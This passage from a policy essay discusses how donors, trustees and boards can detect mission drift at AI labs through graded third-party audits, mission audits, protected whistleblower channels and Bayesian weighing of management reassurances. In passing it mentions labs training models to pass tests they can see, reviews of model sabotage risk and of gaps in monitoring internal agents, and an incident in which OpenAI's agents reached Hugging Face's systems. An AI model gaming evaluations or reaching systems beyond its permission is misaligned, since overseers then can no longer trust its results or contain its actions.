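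| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

If a lab has promised to give safety research 10% of its computing power, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to accept the company's figure. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare a sample of allocation records with what the safety team says it received, but would assume that nobody had forged the records. At AAL-3, the auditor would track the computing power continuously, and at AAL-4 the findings should hold even if management were trying to cheat.

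AAL-2 is probably the right level for an overseer worried about drift. Drift usually shows up as a gap between policy and practice, which an AAL-1 auditor would miss, and it seldom involves the elaborate fraud that only the top levels can catch. AAL-2 is also the highest level likely to be available soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with some investment, and they tentatively estimated early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4.

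At any level, the auditor needs enough time, prompt answers to questions and a way to run tests without the lab watching, since a lab that sees the tests can train its models to pass them. The auditor sometimes also needs a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out what would happen if they failed.

The proposal's rules on independence get stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors, limits on how much an auditor can rely on one client, and disclosure of the contract's terms. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the money to come from someone other than the lab. Given what happened in Gujarat, this looks like a mistake, because only the lower levels are available for now, and at those levels a lab can still pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues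 acknowledge that companies' freedom to choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### The standard, the draft and the published report

The auditor should test the lab against each promise in the baseline, using the promise's dated wording. Safety is harder to audit because nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for the most capable models. If the auditor uses the lab's current safety policy, the lab can pass by weakening the policy. The auditor should instead use the policy in force at the start of the period and list every change since. It should also write down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results, but stay free to widen the inquiry if it finds something unexpected.

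Management should see the draft, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose the draft says that the safety team received 6% of the lab's computing power instead of the promised 10%. If the lab shows that the auditor overlooked a data centre and the true figure is 8%, the auditor should correct it. But the auditor should refuse to change "below the promised level" to "broadly in line with the commitment". Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct facts and add evidence at fixed points, and would have the auditor record the company's objections. The overseer should receive the draft on the same day as management, so it can see what changed in the final report.

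Under the proposal, the board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary or a redacted copy. The auditor should write that summary, since a lab could make an unflattering report sound positive. The contract should also fix the publication date before the work starts, so that the lab can't publish only the favorable audits.

Readers need to know what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, how much assurance it offers, and what it concluded. If the lab refused access without a good reason, the auditor should say so and count the refusal against the lab, as financial auditors do.

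### After a bad finding

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. An AI lab that fails an audit may face only uncomfortable questions from its board. The contract should therefore set a deadline for fixing the problem, require the auditor to test again, and specify what happens if the lab fails a second time. For example, a donor could withhold the next instalment, OpenAI's safety committee could hold back a release, and Anthropic's trustees could replace the directors they chose.

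These consequences should start with small breaches. The plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator and apparently changed little. Drift consists largely of small breaches, so an overseer who saves every penalty for a catastrophe will not deter it. A modest automatic response, such as requiring a monthly report until the lab is back above 10%, would probably do more good than a penalty so severe that nobody is willing to use it.

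An overseer who has read a bad finding can hardly claim later not to have known about it, so the limitations period for suing may start that day if it hasn't already. Before giving the lab six months to fix the problem, the overseer should ask it to sign a tolling agreement, which would pause that period.

### What labs have agreed to, and what outsiders have reviewed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, have an internal team check them, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee receive the reports and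 make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. The internal team and a timetable for technical controls are also due by the 31st. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

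The reporting line to an independent board committee is a strength, because it gives the auditor someone to tell other than the chief executive. But each company hires its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system, and none of the deadlines covers what the auditor may see or whether outsiders will read the result. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards. They might help write those standards, but then they would be auditing their own advice.

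The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing them. They could still become law, since the accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

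A few outside reviews already exist. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Several of them work for METR, so they are not neutral judges, but AAL-1 is the lowest of their four grades. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors AI agents inside the company.

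These reviews show that a lab can give knowledgeable outsiders access and survive the publication of their criticism. They were not typical, at least up to December 2025, because most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used.

### Auditing the mission as well as the models

A lab could pass a safety audit in the same week it moved its researchers out of its charity. It could also keep every promise to its donors and still release a dangerous model. Overseers therefore need both a safety audit and an audit of the lab's commitments to its charity and donors, but existing proposals mostly describe safety audits. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on misuse, unintended behaviour by models, security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They would examine a company's governance only where it affects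 safety and security. The accord is even narrower, since its auditors check the controls on models.

An audit of the mission would cover control, money, the use of assets and kept promises.

| Part | Question | Records | Example of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Can the people responsible for the mission still overrule everyone else, and have they ever done so? | Charter, shareholder agreements, board minutes | An empty board seat cost the trustees' appointees their majority for five months |
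| Money | Whose income depends on growth, and whose depends on the mission? | Investor contracts, executives' pay, budgets | Managers earn bonuses for revenue and none for safety |
| Use of assets | Did staff, technology or computing power leave the mission-bound body, and at what price? | Transfer agreements, valuations, payroll | The charity gave up its research for much less than it was worth |
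| Kept promises | Did the lab meet each promise in the baseline? | Usage logs, test reports, committee minutes | Safety research received 6% of computing power instead of 10% |

The first audit should go back to the lab's original promises, as the overseers' own reviews of the baseline do, and later audits can update its findings. For each promise, the auditor should report whether the lab kept it, broke it or openly withdrew it, or whether the records are too poor to tell. The auditor should not give an overall grade, because the lab would advertise it, and should leave the overseers to judge whether the lab has betrayed its mission.

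An auditor can also settle some questions without revealing secrets. For example, Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. An auditor could read the targets and tell the trustees whether meeting them would require the company to break a safety commitment.

Lawyers and accountants can do most of this work, with an engineer to read the usage logs, and none of it requires access to a model's weights. Unlike a safety tester, though, the auditor can't run an experiment to find out why a board did something. If the minutes record only that directors "discussed" a transfer, the auditor will have to interview them and may get the same reassurances as everyone else. An overseer with little money could start by asking the safety auditors to add a few questions about the mission, since an AAL-2 auditor would see the records of computing power anyway.

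### Objections

Audits cost money and take up engineers' time. The money is trivial for a large lab. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be about 0.015% of the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024. That price is far too much for a donor who gave $50,000, but small donors can pool their money or ask the lab for an audit it has already commissioned, along with the auditor's contract. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call both numbers tentative.

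Labs have good reason to fear leaks, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without any safeguards. But companies already show secrets to accountants and possible buyers. An auditor can read documents on the lab's premises and devices, and can split the work so that few people see the most sensitive parts. Technology that protects both sides' secrets during a test is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The risk of leaks is therefore a fair reason to restrict access to weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold board minutes.

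The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Many of the people who understand these systems hold shares in the labs, so excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the lab and require other team members to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as specialists under an independent lead. That compromise seems reasonable for testing models, but it is unnecessary for an audit of the mission because plenty of accountants have never worked for an AI company.

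Even an auditor with guaranteed pay may depend on the lab for access. If the lab can refuse to readmit the auditor next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The overseer should therefore hold the right of access and grant it to whichever auditor it appoints, for a term that management can't cut short.

Passing a narrow audit may do more harm than having no audit. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-1 auditor that finds no evidence, within a three-week evaluation, that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The lab could shorten this to "independently audited" in a press release. Financial auditors have long had this problem. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, though the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed that it doesn't. The contract can require the lab to quote the auditor's conclusion in full or not at all, and can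 make the conclusion lapse when the lab changes the model or policy that the auditor examined. An overseer should still not treat a clean report as proof of honesty, since auditors uncover only a minority of corporate frauds.

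## Giving staff a way to reach overseers directly

Auditors spend a few weeks or months with a lab, but its employees are there all year, and some of them see drift in their ordinary work. An accountant might record the transfer of a charity's research to a company, or an engineer might notice that the safety team's chips have gone to another project. If they tell anyone, they usually tell a manager. An overseer who gives them a safe way to report directly gets information that management doesn't control.

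### Who finds corporate wrongdoing

Employees expose more large frauds than auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Of the 152 cases not exposed by the company's own board or managers, employees exposed 17%, the largest share. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

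The true share for employees may be higher, since employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The researchers also credited only whoever first brought each scandal to light. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower.

Tips matter even more in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases that examiners had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Most of these cases involved people stealing from their employer, and the median loss was only $104,000, so they don't much resemble mission drift. But overseers of labs mostly worry about the people at the top,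 and frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft. Companies whose use of their system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

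These figures don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. An overseer also can't tell from fewer lawsuits whether managers fixed the problems they heard about or settled them quietly before any outsider found out. Some evidence suggests that outside reports change conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that companies facing allegations from whistleblowers misreported their finances less for at least two years.

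These studies count only misconduct that came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much stays hidden by looking at the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the firm collapsed, its clients faced much closer scrutiny, and more of their old frauds emerged than at other companies. The comparison suggests that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. Nobody knows how many employees knew about the rest and kept quiet. Mission drift is probably even harder to count, because it often breaks no law.

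### What keeps lab staff quiet

Employees who speak up often suffer for it. Among the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous.

Staff who speak out at AI labs can lose shares worth far more than their salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox published the story on 17 May 2024 and reported that the agreement also barred people from acknowledging that it existed. The law offered little help, but the press coverage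 saved Kokotajlo's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

The exit agreements also misled anyone overseeing OpenAI. A donor who asked former employees about the mission in 2023 might have heard no complaints and reasonably concluded that nobody had any.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough. They asked labs for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert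 body.

In the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But the reports went first to the executive in charge of the policy, and went straight to directors only if they were about that executive.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably can't either. Some of them may decide it is safer to say nothing.

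### What the law protects in late 2026

California's *SB 53* bars AI developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

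Protection for reporting breaches of the act is useful against drift because a large developer breaches the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. An engineer who reports that the lab skipped a test required by the framework is therefore protected, even if nobody was in danger.

However, the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists removing contractors among the changes to the bill. The accountants and lawyers who would see a charity's assets being transferred are unlikely to be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report lawbreaking, but a lawful transfer can also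 be mission drift.

Whether SB 53 protects a report also depends on who receives it. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate. It doesn't protect reports to donors, and it protects reports to Anthropic's trustees only if they count as having authority over the employee.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Every quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This way, directors hear about problems a chief executive might prefer to keep from them. But the lab still runs the channel, and a director may wait up to three months to see a report.

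The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects more people, including contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may go straight to the authorities instead, and may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied these rules to breaches of the act. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which could cover a lab that follows only the wording of its duties. It is less clear how much the directive would help staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

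No U.S. federal law yet specifically protects AI staff who blow the whistle. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it there in July 2026. In June its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

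The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, safety or national security, without requiring them to show that a law was broken or that 50 casualties were likely. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had warned officials before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

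Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to respond appropriately, so an employer could use any token response as a defence. It doesn't cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53. It also leaves out many people who work for outside evaluators, although they may be the first to learn that a lab has misreported its test results. The audit contract would therefore need to protect the auditor's staff.

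A competing proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), could weaken SB 53's protections. It has its own section on retaliation, but it would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The table applies these laws to four reports an employee might make.

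| What the employee reports | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab skipped a test that its safety framework requires | Protects covered employees | Protects them if this also breaches the AI Act | Protects them only if there is a substantial danger or a breach of federal law |
| The lab openly weakened its framework | Protects them only if a catastrophic danger results | Protects them only if the lab now falls short of the AI Act | Protects them only if a substantial danger results |
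| Safety research got 5% of computing power instead of the 10% promised to donors | No protection unless the framework includes the promise | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| The charity lawfully moved its researchers into a company | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Selling shares to the public brings a lab under securities law, including the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewards and protects people who report securities fraud. But as Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025) explain in *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, the Act doesn't protect those who report it only inside the company. An employee who tells a director and waits for an answer may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

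### Designing the channel

Overseers can use a gift agreement, a charter or a settlement to protect staff who report mission drift that breaks no law. The document should let employees enforce that protection themselves. Otherwise, an employee who loses a job for reporting has to rely on the overseer to sue.

Reports should go to the overseer, or to an outside firm that works for the overseer, without passing through management. When whistleblowers in ACFE's cases didn't use a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor, who may be involved or may soften the message. Boeing's internal process had no link to the board. A link to the board might not be enough at OpenAI, because Altman sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. A report about the chief executive needs a named recipient who can keep it from the other directors, or a route to the attorney general.

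The channel should let employees answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. A web form can do this by issuing a case number and password, which the employee can use to log in later from a personal phone and read the overseer's reply. If overseers can't ask questions, they may be left with a single alarming sentence and no way to check it. The system shouldn't run on the lab's own network, where the company could see who had opened the page.

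The baseline should determine what staff can report. For example, they could report any fact suggesting that the lab has broken a listed promise, plans to break one, or has misled an overseer about one, "whether or not this is lawful". A vaguer invitation would attract mostly personnel complaints. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned human resources, such as harassment or discrimination, and 0.7% concerned accounting. Personnel complaints deserve an answer, but from someone trained to handle them.

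The overseer could promise to acknowledge a report within seven days, decide within 30 whether to investigate, and send monthly updates after that. These deadlines also protect the overseer, because a detailed report can start the limitations period, as a bad audit finding can.

Protection from retaliation has to include equity. Suppose a researcher who earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in shares loses both the job and the shares after making a report. For a year out of work, the double back pay in the federal bill would come to $600,000, less than a third of the value of the shares. The bill also allows compensation for other losses, but Gitau and colleagues want it to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. A contract can bar the lab from cancelling shares or blocking their sale. It can also adopt two other proposals from Gitau and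 colleagues, by protecting foreign employees' visas and by treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

Rewards are harder to get right. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in other industries. An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found no increase in frivolous suits. But *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research suggesting that oversized payouts can discourage people from raising problems internally, and so delay a fix. Mission drift also seldom leads to the recovery of money that a whistleblower could share. An overseer with money to spend would probably do better to cover an employee's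 legal fees and lost shares than to offer a reward.

### Checking a report without exposing its source

Suppose an employee reports that safety research received 6% of the lab's computing power last quarter, not the promised 10%, and that only five people have seen the figure. If the overseer emails the chief executive the next morning to ask about "the 6%", management will suspect that one of those five people reported it.

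The overseer should first use the channel to ask the employee what they saw firsthand, what they inferred, who else knows and which record would prove the claim. The overseer can then request that record in a way that would have been normal without a tip. This is easier if the overseer already has the right to pick figures from the baseline each quarter and demand the logs behind them.

Even a routine request can expose a source. If the baseline has 20 figures and the overseer normally picks two at random, each figure has a 10% chance of being picked. An overseer who always asks for a figure after a tip about it is then ten times as likely to request it as in an ordinary quarter, and a suspicious manager could work this out. If the overseer normally asks for ten figures, the chance is 50%, so a request for the figure in the tip is only twice as likely as usual. The overseer doesn't have to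 study all ten closely. They should also ask for several quarters of data at once, so that the dates don't point to a particular meeting.

An auditor can make the request instead, as part of work already under way. The overseer should not forward or quote the employee's documents, because a lab can vary the wording slightly in each copy to trace a leak. If so few people know a fact that any question about it would identify the source, the overseer should explain this and let the employee decide, unless lives are at risk.

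Once the overseer has the usage log, it no longer needs to rely on the employee. It can show management the log, ask for an explanation and correct any mistake without revealing that anyone made a report.

### Mistakes, leaks and silence

Some reports will be wrong, because an engineer may see only part of the lab's computing power. Stubben and Welch also mention the worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file weak complaints to gain legal protection. But a selfish motive doesn't make a report false, and an overseer can check a usage log regardless of why someone mentioned it. Managers should get a chance to answer before the overseer reaches a finding, and the protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate lies.

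Leaks are a more serious risk at an AI lab than at most companies, because a report that included a model's weights or instructions for bypassing its safeguards could do more harm than the problem it described. Overseers should therefore tell staff to give a sensitive document's name, date and location instead of uploading it. Overseers can then use their information rights to request the document, or send an expert to read it on the premises. A channel that works may also reduce leaks, because employees who get an answer have less reason to call a journalist.

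Overseers can easily miss that a reporting channel is failing if the only sign is a lack of reports. Many executive teams told researchers that their goal was to receive no reports, according to an article republished by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems. The article notes that this isn't hard to achieve if a company doesn't tell employees about the system or make them comfortable using it.

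An overseer can learn more from silence when employees are more willing to speak. Suppose ten employees know that the lab has broken a promise, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting, the overseer has a 60% chance of hearing nothing. If each has a 20% chance, that falls to 11%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the chance of silence may be higher.

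An overseer should publish a quarterly count of reports alongside the number of staff, without details that could identify anyone. From 2027, California's attorney general must produce a similar yearly count of the SB 53 reports that office has reviewed. The overseer should also anonymously survey staff, including people who left that year, on whether they know about the channel and would use it. It can test the channel by having a volunteer inside the lab submit a harmless report without warning the people who handle reports. If nobody replies within seven days, the overseer can infer very little about the lab from a count of zero in the previous quarter.

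## Weighing a reassurance and deciding when to act

Even an overseer with a baseline, information rights, an auditor and a staff channel will hear from management more often than from anyone else, and much of what it hears will be some version of "the mission is intact". The overseer has to decide how much weight to give these reassurances, and when to stop asking questions and act.

### Why a costless statement carries little information

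*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't, and sends the receiver a message about it. Sending the message doesn't in itself make the sender worse off, whether it is true or false, and the receiver can't check it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both, and can't promise beforehand how it will respond. Each side understands the other's motives, and the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if it knew the fact.

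Under these assumptions, the sender reveals at most a range in which the fact lies, and that range gets wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, works through a version simple enough to apply to an invented lab. Suppose the lab's faithfulness to its mission is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The overseer wants to give management as many units of freedom as the lab's score, so a lab at 40 should get 40 units. Management always wants 10 more. If the overseer believed exact figures, management at a lab scoring 40 would claim 50, so the overseer can't trust exact figures.

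The most informative arrangement that can last has only two messages, a bad one from labs below 30 and a good one from labs above 30. The overseer responds to each message with the middle of its range, 15 units for the bad message and 65 for the good one. A lab at exactly 30 wants 40 units, which is equally far from both responses. Every lab above 30 prefers to send the good message, so a lab at 35 makes the same claim as a lab at 95.

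If management wants only 5 extra units, it can credibly tell overseers which of three ranges applies: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. If it wants 25 or more, overseers learn nothing from its messages. The ranges are narrowest at the bottom, so an admission of trouble is more precise than good news. An admission is also easier to believe, because managers who want more freedom seldom gain by making their lab look worse.

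Sometimes talk is useless even when interests are close. If the overseer ignores every message, management has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the overseer is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling. It is the only possible outcome when the overseer has two choices and management wants the same one whatever the facts. A plain reassurance about the mission comes close to this case, since faithful and drifting executives both want the overseer to leave them alone.

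An overseer can learn more from management by asking for comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller knows what two products are worth to a buyer, who will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer would learn nothing from praise for both products, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. When the buyer learns which is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. An overseer could likewise ask management which of two safety promises is further behind, instead of whether safety is on track. The answer is less informative if management badly wants to keep the overseer from examining one of them.

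### What makes a reassurance worth more

A statement is more credible when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, and whether they do depends on the subject. A lab's executives want to stop thieves from copying its models about as much as any overseer does, but they may be less willing to delay a profitable release. Overseers can therefore have good reason to believe an executive about security and much less reason to believe the same executive about the release date.

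Deterrents to lying also make reassurances more informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) changes the cheap-talk model so that a false message leaves the sender worse off, and a bigger lie does more so. The deterrent might be a penalty after a random audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Messages then become informative, but almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver discounts what it hears, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than they are. Senders with poor results end up revealing them, while those with good results cluster at the strongest claims. An overseer therefore learns more from "we met seven of our nine targets" than from a claim of the strongest kind, such as "our commitment has never been stronger". As the deterrent grows, the exaggeration shrinks and senders come close to telling the truth.

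Kartik also points to experiments in which people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. An executive's unsupported reassurance therefore probably gives overseers a little information.

The easiest way for an overseer to make false reassurances risky is to check them later. Suppose the chief executive signs a statement each quarter that safety research received at least 10% of the lab's computing power, and an auditor tests one quarter in four at random. If a false statement forfeits a $2 million bonus, each lie costs the executive $500,000 on average. That would deter an executive from lying to hide a small embarrassment, but not from lying to protect a $10 billion investment.

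### Why managers may tell a strict board less

Management may tell a tougher overseer less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive, who has private information and chooses whether to share it. Sharing brings better advice, but it also lets the board monitor more intensively, which the chief executive dislikes. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so the chief executive may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

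This argument for friendliness is weaker for an overseer of a mission. In the model, the board depends on what the chief executive volunteers. A board that can read usage logs and question staff loses much less when the chief executive becomes guarded. The argument also requires that the chief executive value the board's advice. Anthropic's trustees have no role in daily strategy, so they have little advice to offer in return for candour and would gain less by being friendly. And a friendly board that learns of drift may do nothing about it.

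Adams and Ferreira also compare boards that both advise and monitor management with systems that split those roles between two boards. A lab could similarly let executives take problems to advisers who have no power over their jobs, and have a separate committee monitor the mission using figures from auditors.

### Updating on a reassurance, a refusal and a finding

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an overseer's mind. The overseer multiplies the prior odds of drift by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is at a drifting lab than at a faithful one.

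The numbers in this example are illustrative. The overseer starts with a 20% chance that the lab is drifting, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Management then says that the mission is intact. Suppose 95% of drifting labs would say so, and 98% of faithful ones. Multiplying the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, lowers them to 0.242. The chance of drift is then 19.5%, half a percentage point lower than before the reassurance.

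Next, the lab refuses to allow a check, which is three times as likely at a drifting lab as at one that isn't (30% against 10%). The odds of drift rise to 0.727, a 42% chance. An auditor who gets access another way then reports a broken promise, which is five times as likely under drift (50% against 10%). The odds rise to 3.64, a 78% chance.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary labs.

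| Evidence so far | Drifting labs that fit it | Faithful labs that fit it | Chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Management gives a reassurance | 1,900 | 7,840 | 19.5% |
| It also refuses a check | 570 | 784 | 42% |
| An audit also finds a broken promise | 285 | 78 | 78% |

The overseer would learn more from a missing routine reassurance than from receiving one. Only 5% of drifting labs and 2% of faithful ones fail to give one, so silence would raise the chance of drift from 20% to 38%. The overseer would also learn more from a reassurance that carries a penalty if false. If 95% of faithful labs but only 40% of drifting ones would sign a specific statement on those terms, a signature would lower the chance of drift from 20% to about 10%.

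The answer depends a lot on the starting estimate. An overseer who began at 5% would reach only 43% after the same reassurance, refusal and finding. Two honest trustees could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether the lab is probably drifting. They would do better to write down their starting estimates and ratios before the evidence arrives, because afterwards it is easy to read a refusal as support for what they already believed.

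Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that one sign doesn't make another more or less likely among drifting labs, or among faithful ones. But signs often share a cause. A faithful lab with chaotic records might refuse a check because it can't find the logs, then get a bad audit finding for the same reason. Suppose that 30% of faithful labs that refused would get a bad finding, instead of 10%. A bad finding is then only 1.7 times as likely for a drifting lab as for a faithful one, and it raises the chance of drift from 42% to 55%, not 78%. If the auditor gave the bad finding only because the lab refused, the finding adds no evidence and the chance stays at 42%.

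Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If faithful labs that refuse a check are mostly very careful about security, and only 5% of them would fail an audit, the same finding raises the chance to 88%. Before multiplying, an overseer should ask what innocent explanation would account for both signs. The same question applies to repeated reassurances, because an executive who gave one in January will almost certainly give another in April.

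### Weighing false alarms against delay

How sure an overseer needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that asking a faithful lab for a document does 1 unit of harm in wasted effort, while failing to ask a drifting lab does 19 units of harm to the mission. Asking is worthwhile once the chance of drift passes 1 in 20, or 5%. Suing a faithful lab, or removing a good chief executive, might do 60 units of harm, compared with 20 for letting drift continue. The threshold is then 60 out of 80, or 75%. With these invented numbers, the overseer in the example should have asked for documents before anything looked wrong, and after the audit it has only just enough evidence to sue.

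A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drift. If overseers sued every lab in the table that refused a check, they would sue 570 drifting labs and 784 faithful ones. If they waited for a bad audit result, they would sue only 78 faithful labs but miss half of the 570 drifting ones. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, which is a reason to pay for the audit.

Waiting can also bar a lawsuit, because in California the time limit for suing can start at the first suspicion, perhaps when the overseer puts the chance of drift at only 20% or 40%. An overseer who expects to need years to reach 75% should ask for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit.

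### What to do when a warning sign appears

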